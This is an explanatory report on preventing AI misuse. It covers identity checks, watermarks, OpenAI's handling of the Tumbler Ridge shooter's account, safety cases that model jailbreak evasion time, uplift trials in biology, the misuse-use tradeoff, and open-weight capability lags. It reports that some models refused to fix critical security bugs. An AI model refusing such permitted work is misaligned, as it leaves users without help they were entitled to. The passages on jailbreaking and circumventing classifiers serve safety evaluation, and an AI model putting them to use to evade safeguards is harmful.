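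Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called OpenAI's verification of organisations a "baby step". She pointed out that it didn't cover their individual users, and that criminals can take over a login after its owner has passed the check. The cases in Anthropic's report support her second objection. Someone with a stolen key uses an account whose real owner may have passed every check. One Russian-speaking criminal also built copies of other online services' verification pages. Victims completed a real identity check through the copy, and he captured their documents and the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that he used this method against an AI company, but the method isn't specific to the services he attacked.

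Identity checks also don't show what someone intends to do. The French agency behind the fake news sites was a working business that could presumably have produced valid documents. Knowing its name would have helped investigators only after the misuse.

A provider can demand identity documents from everyone or only from users who look suspicious. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to comply. This spares most users, but it works only after something else has raised suspicion. Checking everyone would catch more disposable accounts, but the provider would hold a large store of identity documents, and people who need anonymity, such as dissidents, would lose it. Anthropic's own cases include Chinese and Iranian security agencies that were hunting for dissidents. Requiring identity only for the most dangerous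 capabilities is a compromise, discussed in a later section.

### Watermarks in the output

A watermark could help with the first step, tracing harmful text back to the model that wrote it. In a common design, software uses a secret key to select certain words and makes the model slightly more likely to write them. A detector with the key counts how often those words appear.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the words in ordinary text would count as favoured by chance, and that the watermark raises this to 60%. A 1,000-word article would then contain about 500 favoured words by chance and about 600 with the watermark, a count that would almost never occur without it. In a 50-word comment, the counts would be about 25 and 30. About one unmarked comment in ten would contain at least 30 favoured words, so the detector would provide little evidence about a single short comment, which is what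 propagandists often post.

This design also identifies only the model. To identify the account, the watermark would have to carry a code that distinguishes more than a billion users, which takes about 30 bits and therefore a longer text. If the provider keeps its users' conversations, it can search them for the published text instead, as OpenAI did with the six tweets. Both methods work less well when people edit the output, and some users in OpenAI's report already removed long dashes to make text look human.

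Watermarks are useless when the output never becomes public, as with a plan for a break-in or advice on recruiting an informant. They also do little against misuse of open-weight models, because users can switch the watermarking off. Their best use is probably to help a social network recognise long, unedited articles from a hosted model. Even then, a watermark would show only which model an article came from, and an honest journalist's article could carry the same watermark.

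### When to tell the police

A provider that has traced a dangerous account to a person has to decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over a user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. Its abuse detection identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The messages described scenarios of gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of the Journal's reporting, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. The company's leaders decided against it and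 only banned the account. The user then opened a second one.

OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). The company judged that the suspect's messages did not meet this test and contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

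By 26 February, OpenAI was saying that changes it had since made would have brought the messages to the attention of the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised the Canadian government further steps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, but David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. OpenAI's assurance concerns a single case whose outcome is now known. To judge the changes, we would also need to know how many other people OpenAI would report to the police under them.

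It's uncertain whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew the shooter. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News, a weaker source than the news agencies. Given that history, officers might have taken a warning from OpenAI more seriously than the company took its own evidence, or they might have concluded that they had already done what they could.

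Reports to the police raise a privacy objection because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Someone who describes violence may be asking for help with violent thoughts, or may be a novelist writing a scene. If users expect the company to pass their words to the police, some of those who most need help will stop asking for it. Wrongly reporting someone can do more harm than wrongly closing their account, because it can bring armed officers to the door of a person in a mental health crisis. It can also give the police private conversations they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. A company that operates worldwide must also decide which police forces it will help, and some governments regard criticism as a threat to public safety.

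These are good reasons to keep the threshold high, but they don't justify OpenAI's old requirement that a threat be imminent, which excludes almost anyone still months from acting, however serious the threat. A provider could drop that requirement but still look for signs of a credible threat, such as a named target together with access to weapons, and have a person review each case. Even that rule might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge messages, because OpenAI said it had found no credible planning either.

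## Estimating the risk that remains once safeguards are in place

Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The provider can't judge from that figure alone whether the model is safe to offer. If a user can keep rewording a blocked request, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, then a user who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans an account after three blocked requests and a new account takes a week to open, the same 60 tries take more than four months. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but many more people would give up in the second.

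A detection rate also does not measure how many people want such a weapon, how much the answers would help them, or whether they could have managed without the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers. First, they state what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. Second, they list the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time. Third, they gather evidence, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it. Fourth, they plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Fifth, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

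These steps don't specify how much robustness is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the remaining challenge: a developer needs a measure of how well its safeguards work, and a threshold at which it would change who can use the model.

### From test results to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper considers a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, such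 as a certain number of deaths per year.

The concern is misuse by novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of such a project. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them.

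Paid testers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. Testers can reword a request, split it into parts, use other AI models or buy a jailbreak online. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer. The score depends on what the tester learned, so the test also covers harmful goals split across harmless-looking requests. Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards.

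If the developer banned testers' accounts, they would spend little time looking for flaws. It leaves the accounts open instead, tells testers each time it would have banned them, and adds to their record the time needed to replace the account. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a new account takes four days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 20 days.

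The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the period of the test. To convert time into harm, it needs two more estimates. One is a curve that gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. The other is a distribution of how long novices will persist. For any version of the assistant, or for no assistant at all, the expected harm is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

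Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of persistence. Uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the unprotected model's curve, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying success. If a novice makes Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the novice also needs E(r) weeks to get around them, so the same chance of success comes later:

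p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people a year want to carry out a particular attack, and that everyone who puts in the necessary weeks completes it. The work takes 20 weeks with an unprotected model, and safeguards add another 15 weeks.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist that long | Completed attempts | More than without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
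| No AI assistant | 40 | 2% | 20 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Model with safeguards | 35 | 3% | 30 | 10 |
| Safeguards with a serious flaw | 23 | 8% | 80 | 60 |

The working safeguards prevent 70 of the 80 attempts that the unprotected model would have added. In the last row, someone has found a jailbreak that cuts the time needed to evade the safeguards from 15 weeks to 3, and the uplift rises sixfold. The classifier might still block 95% of the requests in the developer's old test set, because none of those requests uses the new jailbreak.

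### Response time as a trigger

Safeguards can weaken after release, when many more people are looking for flaws and sharing what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the model is available. The developer also forecasts the risk over its response time, which is the time between a safeguard failing and the developer repairing it or restricting access. If the forecast reaches the threshold within that period, the developer must immediately strengthen the safeguards or, if that would take too long, restrict access.

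Suppose the developer in the example has set its threshold at 40 additional completed attempts a year. The jailbreak would eventually produce 60 a year, but the increase would be gradual, because someone who starts on the day it appears still needs 23 weeks to finish. People who are already partway through will finish sooner. If progress is steady, someone 28 weeks into a 35-week project has a fifth of the work left, which the jailbreak shortens from seven weeks to less than five. Completed attempts therefore start to rise within weeks and keep rising for months.

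Clymer and colleagues used their own example figures to simulate a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. The risk took three months to reach the threshold. They assumed a response time of one month, which would have been short enough, but they describe that figure as an arbitrary stand-in. A real developer would have to use its actual response time, including the time it takes to notice the failure. If it took ten weeks to learn of a jailbreak that was circulating privately and another month to repair the safeguards, it would miss the simulation's three-month deadline.

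The rule works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about attacks that take a few days, where the harm could come before the developer makes the repair. For harms that fast, including data theft by an agent, the developer needs adequate safeguards from the start or has to withhold the capability.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, recommends a practice from other safety-critical industries, in which a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. At an AI company, that person would usually work for the business that profits from the release.

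### Testing the premises

Some people who misuse AI systems are already skilled. When the AI Security Institute tested how far 14 language models would help with fraud, it used profiles of people without technical skills, people with them, and organised groups. The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, such as the platform for virologists, also involved trained researchers.

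A trained virologist would need much less than 40 weeks without AI, and might not have to evade the safeguards. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that one life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block answers about biological weapons. Anthropic vets these users, and their work may be valuable, but testing how long a novice needs to get past a classifier doesn't measure the risk from an employee who is exempt from it. A developer could estimate the risk from each group separately, but it would then need figures for each group's size, skill and persistence.

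The testers have to be at least as good at evading safeguards as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them well for success, replacing those who do poorly, and giving them no shares in the company. Their hypothetical developer also buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, more than the novice in their example can spend, so someone who finds one would earn more by reporting it than by selling it to a single novice, though they might earn more by selling it to several. Anthropic's bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month, but many more people can look for flaws in a public service, and if one of them publishes a flaw, others can use it.

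Estimates of persistence are mostly guesswork, because nobody can survey would-be mass murderers about how many weeks they would keep trying. In the example, if 6% of people rather than 3% would persist for 35 weeks, the protected model would add 40 attempts instead of 10, with the same test results. Goldstein and Sastry note more generally in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether people overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of malicious use.

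The model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a capable assistant might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't. If the number of would-be attackers doubled to 2,000, the protected AI would lead to 60 completed attempts, compared with 20 without AI. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can adjust each one to overstate the risk. They also warn that a developer that exaggerates every figure will raise false alarms and restrict legitimate users unnecessarily.

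The risk of rare catastrophes is especially hard to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates this risk for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and if a study found that AI also helped significantly with the attack's other stages. The report concludes that the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would mean about 10,000 additional expected deaths a year. That works out at about two million deaths per epidemic.

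Such an estimate is hard to check against experience. If the annual probability of an attack is 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is 99%, and at 0.6% it is still 94%. A provider whose model has been available for years without a disaster therefore can't conclude that its safeguards kept the risk low.

Comparisons over time depend on fewer guesses. The number of people who might attempt an attack and the damage from each success multiply every row of the table equally. If both stay the same, the provider can conclude that the flaw raised uplift sixfold without knowing either, though it still needs the persistence figures. This kind of estimate is therefore more useful for noticing that safeguards have become much weaker than for showing that a release is safe.

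### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can measure how much AI helps novices by giving it to some of them and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

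Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. These were too few successes to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

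AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a pooled analysis, from which they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

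The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Perhaps watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. Or perhaps the participants didn't know how to use the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

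The result also gives reason to be cautious about expert judgement, the source of most of the safety case's inputs. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core sequence. Their figure for the AI group was about five times the actual rate. The trial was too small to rule out their prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate.

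The trial can fill in only a small part of the uplift model. The sessions totalled 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, while a real project might take many months. The organisers supplied the laboratory and many of the materials, so the trial didn't measure whether AI helps people obtain them. They also paid participants by the hour, so good attendance is weak evidence of how long a misuser would persist without pay. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

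Anthropic measured how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, giving participants two days to write a plan. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53. This was below its threshold of 2.8 for requiring stronger safeguards, but the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way. Counting only that margin, the uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 3. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Every plan contained critical errors, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon.

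Anthropic didn't repeat this trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It ran automated tests instead, which can underestimate what a model can do. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, estimates that human participants in one RNA design test had two to ten times the model's resources.

Both trials used models without their usual safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how much uplift remains when safeguards are in place. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined this for biology assistants by testing whether an additional safeguard improves on what the provider's model already does. Two set-ups built on Claude Opus appeared to distinguish well between harmful and harmless requests, but that ability came entirely from the provider's model. The paper concludes that its evidence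 doesn't show a reduction in biological risk.

### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a full numerical estimate like the one Clymer and colleagues describe. The closest is Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which rates the contribution of its models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic believes the same rating would apply to the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices.

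Anthropic's reasoning partly resembles the safety case. It expects a biological attack to take months of work, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks that would keep working for that long and that many people could find. It pays outside companies to search for them on hidden parts of the internet. How and how fast it responds depends on how widely known and effective a jailbreak is, what a repair would cost, and how much the repair would disrupt legitimate use. The safety case would also require a fixed response time and a forecast to compare it with.

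A rating in words can't show whether a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues start by converting levels such as "low" into numbers, because otherwise nobody can determine when the risk has moved from one level to the next. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had not set a numerical target because a precise one was difficult to identify while the danger itself remained uncertain and unproven. Given how weak the inputs are, that is a fair objection to a single figure, but not to publishing a range with its assumptions, as GovAI did.

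METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low too, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. The finding doesn't carry over to the section on weapons, but it is a reason to check a company's argument before accepting its rating of itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the next report, in August 2026, but didn't, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

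The August report disclosed a failure that the safety case hardly covers. The safety case's last main claim is that the safeguards will stay in place, and part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. The failure at Anthropic was internal. For eleven months, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, during this period, before it had noticed the gap. It has since raised the rating, though no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger.

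Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic presumably knows who they are, so the gap probably added less risk than the same failure on its public service would have. But a provider that takes eleven months to notice a failure can't count on a one-month response time. Reviewing stored conversations is one way to notice failures sooner. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that such reviews could reveal jailbreaks in actual use, but by February 2026 it had made them a lower priority for weapons misuse because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

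## Weighing misuse prevented against use lost

A provider could prevent all misuse of its model by closing the service, but that would also end every legitimate use. So even a reliable estimate of the remaining risk doesn't settle whether to restrict access. Anderljung and Hazell call this conflict the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a formula for weighing the harm a measure prevents against the benefits it takes away.

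### The value ratio and the targetedness ratio

The formula multiplies two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

At a ratio of 1, misuse does as much harm as legitimate use does good. Both totals include effects on people other than the user. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it, which would make email less useful to everyone. Restrictions can also harm people other than those who lose access, since academics who can no longer use a model can't look for its flaws.

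The targetedness ratio describes the measure itself. It compares how much the measure reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuse caught ÷ share of legitimate use caught) × (average effect on the misuse caught ÷ average effect on the use caught)

The first fraction is a detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text with a recall of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a ratio of less than 3, which they thought might not be good enough. The early version of Anthropic's 2025 weapons classifier refused about 44% of consumer traffic, so its ratio was at most 2.3. The later version's ratio was about 250, though its recall and refusal rate come from different tests.

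The second fraction depends on what people do after the measure blocks them. If a blocked misuser succeeds some other way half the time, and a blocked administrator loses only a tenth of the value because they can retry on a weaker model, the fraction is 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Multiplying the value ratio by the targetedness ratio gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. A measure that scores above 1 prevents more than it costs, leaving aside the expense of running it. (In words, the 2023 paper defines targetedness with the loss of use on top, which is the equation upside down. The equation is evidently the intended version, because the paper treats a high ratio as a point in a measure's favour.)

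Suppose a service has one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that stops 80% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use has a targetedness ratio of 80 and a score of 8 (80 × 0.1). A total cut-off stops all of both, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and its score is 0.1. The table values each legitimate use at one unit and also includes a minor measure that stops 1% of misuse and 0.001% of legitimate use.

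| Measure | Harm prevented | Value lost | Score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 800 | 100 | 8 | 700 |
| Total cut-off | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | −9,000 |
| Minor measure | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.9 |

The minor measure has by far the best score but prevents hardly any harm. A provider can use the score to judge whether a measure is better than doing nothing, but should compare net benefits when choosing between measures.

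### What a total cut-off adds to a filter

For every 10,000 uses, a provider that already runs the filter would stop the remaining 0.2 misuses and 9,900 legitimate uses by adding the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore worthwhile only if one misuse does more harm than 9,900 ÷ 0.2 = 49,500 legitimate uses do good.

If one misuse outweighed 20,000 uses, the filter would have a net benefit of 15,900 units, compared with 10,000 for the cut-off. The formula alone can mislead here, because it would give the cut-off a score of 2, which looks like a reason to adopt it.

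The threshold also depends on how well the filter works. If it catches 95% of misuse, preventing one further misuse would have to outweigh losing 198,000 uses before cutting off access was justified. If a new jailbreak reduced the catch rate to 20%, the threshold would fall to about 12,400. A provider could therefore be right to keep a model available in March and to restrict it in April, even if the model and its users had not changed.

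The provider also has options between the filter and the cut-off. Suppose all the misuse in the example occurs among the 1% of requests that concern network security. If the provider declined every such request instead of filtering, it would prevent 1,000 units of harm and lose 100 uses, for a score of 10. But the provider can only guess how much a security question is worth. If it is worth ten ordinary ones, because the answer protects a company's network, the score falls to 1.

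### Three conditions for restricting capabilities

Few of these inputs are known. The number of misuses includes those nobody noticed, and Anderljung and Hazell list estimating the tradeoff as a task for future research. They also offer three conditions that a decision-maker can judge without exact figures: measures at later steps of the Misuse Chain are too weak, the harm from misuse is large, and there is a targeted way to restrict the capability.

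Large harm raises the value ratio, and a targeted restriction raises the targetedness ratio. The formula has no separate term for the weakness of later measures, but weaker measures leave more harm for the restriction to prevent. If banks' fraud checks would stop nine tenths of a scam's losses anyway, an AI provider should count only the remaining tenth as the benefit of its restriction.

It matters whether all three conditions have to hold. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel join them with "and" in their journal abstract, as the 2023 paper did, but Anderljung and Hazell require only "some or all" of them in their shorter summary. The looser version fits their examples better. DeepNude, which undresses people in photographs, does so much more harm than good that a restriction doesn't need to be targeted, and they call it "a blessing, not a curse" if the restriction makes the system worthless.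 A watermark barely affects legitimate use, so it can be worth adding even when the harm is modest. The benefits of drug-design software may outweigh the misuse, but the possible harm is severe enough to justify spending a lot on a restriction that separates harmful from legitimate use.

### People who switch to another model

The calculations so far assume that a misuser who loses access gives up. If half the misusers who lose access can do the same harm with another model, the cut-off prevents only half as much harm, and it is worthwhile only if one misuse does more harm than about 99,000 legitimate uses do good. Legitimate users can switch too. If half of their uses were just as valuable on another model, the cut-off would also lose only half as much value, and the threshold would return to 49,500.

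Some users can switch to another model more easily than others. A determined criminal may be willing to set up an open-weight model, while an office worker does without. The provider also can no longer monitor a misuser who leaves, so a restriction can make that person harder to trace later.

In July 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. That example is one developer's account, but the argument is sound for any task on which the alternative is as good and as easy to get, though not for tasks that only the restricted models can do.

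### Why a restriction gains time

Even those tasks may not stay out of reach for long. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of policy target: the frontier, meaning whichever models are most advanced at the time, and a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Training the most advanced model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any given level of capability falls quickly once someone reaches it. A rule aimed at the frontier can therefore focus on a few huge computing clusters, while a rule meant to keep one dangerous capability from terrorists has to cover more and more people and machines as that capability gets cheaper.

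Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs never became that easy to make, but Toner writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

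Later figures support her on costs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the cost of running two models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures don't measure the cost of training a rival, but running costs do affect how many people can afford to use the capability.

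Toner concludes that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it indefinitely. She calls the delay between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, society knows what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, governments could help the operators of power and water systems improve their defences, and security firms could use the best models to build new tools. For biological attacks, governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this work can be done without AI.

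She sees two ways to gain more time. Developers can delay wide release, which she supports if the delay is limited and targeted. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, for instance by testing how much their models help people make weapons, so that preparation starts earlier.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. If a capability would cause 10 units of harm a month once it was widely available, a six-month delay prevents 60 units. If defenders also use those months to halve the harm from later attacks, they prevent another 300 units over the following five years. If nobody prepares, the delay prevents only the first 60 units, and the provider's legitimate users still lose six months of access.

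### The case for nonproliferation

The opposing view is that some capabilities are too dangerous to let spread at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make nonproliferation to rogue actors one of three parts of a national strategy, alongside deterrence and competitiveness. They argue that widely available AI systems with expert hacking or virology skills would make it easier to cause a catastrophe. As Toner summarises their plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers.

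Toner accepts much of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that advanced AI could make massive attacks easier, that some people will try to carry them out, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she objects to making the restrictions permanent because she thinks they would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

The dispute depends largely on how long defences take to build. If an attack becomes widely possible in one year and the defence takes five, relying on adaptation leaves people exposed for four years. An imperfect restriction that kept out most attackers during those years could still save many lives. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that although some people could train their own software for designing toxins, it would help to reduce the number who can cause harm.

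Society has adapted to dangers before, but slowly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), writing about how society could adapt to advanced AI, cite pedestrian road collisions and smoking, both of which rose and then took decades to decline. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several such threats arrive within a few years. Her argument excludes the risk of AI systems themselves taking control.

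The practical disagreement is sometimes smaller than it sounds. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two so defenders can prepare, which is close to her own position. But she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests starting with controls on the physical steps that a biological attack requires, such as ordering DNA and buying specialised equipment. These controls work whether or not the attacker's model is open. The post makes an exception for the release of a model's parameters, which might need stricter rules in advance because nobody can reverse it. It concedes that controls on materials would fail against a future weapon that someone could make quickly from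 ordinary supplies.

### How long the buffer is

One rough measure of the buffer is how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the lag on its general index of model capability had averaged four months since January. For cybersecurity, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and found it comparable to the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

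Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its work on the subject, adds an estimate from October 2025 and a cybersecurity estimate from October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the next version.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
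| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the lag in cybersecurity has shrunk since 2025. Epoch AI's October figure uses a different measure, so it is not good evidence that the lag has grown again. According to Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit.

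The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found signs that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

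*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users. That is true of the capabilities open-weight models already have, but the broader claim looks premature, because CAISI's finding suggests that the best hosted models could still do things worth restricting.

The buffer can also be shorter or longer than the lag. A misuser who can jailbreak the hosted model, as AISI's testers repeatedly did with OpenAI's cyber safeguards, has the capability from the day of release. But many people can't run a large open-weight model themselves, even after its release. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less, so the capability may take several more months to reach anyone with a good home computer.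 None of the cybersecurity estimates apply to biology.

A few months is little time for a hospital or water company to replace old software. Defensive work can also temporarily help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update.

### What the formula leaves out

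The formula uses the average harm of a misuse, which may depend almost entirely on one very rare event. In the earlier example, a misuse does 1,000 units of harm. If it also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe that does a trillion units, the average doubles to 2,000 and the filter is still clearly better than the cut-off. If the chance is one in ten million, the average rises to 101,000 and the cut-off is better, even if half the misusers can switch to another model. No provider could tell from experience which of these probabilities is right.

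When the probabilities are this uncertain, it makes sense to give extra weight to whether a decision can be reversed. A provider that restricts a hosted model unnecessarily can restore access, so its users lose only the use they would have had in the meantime, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't undo the release.

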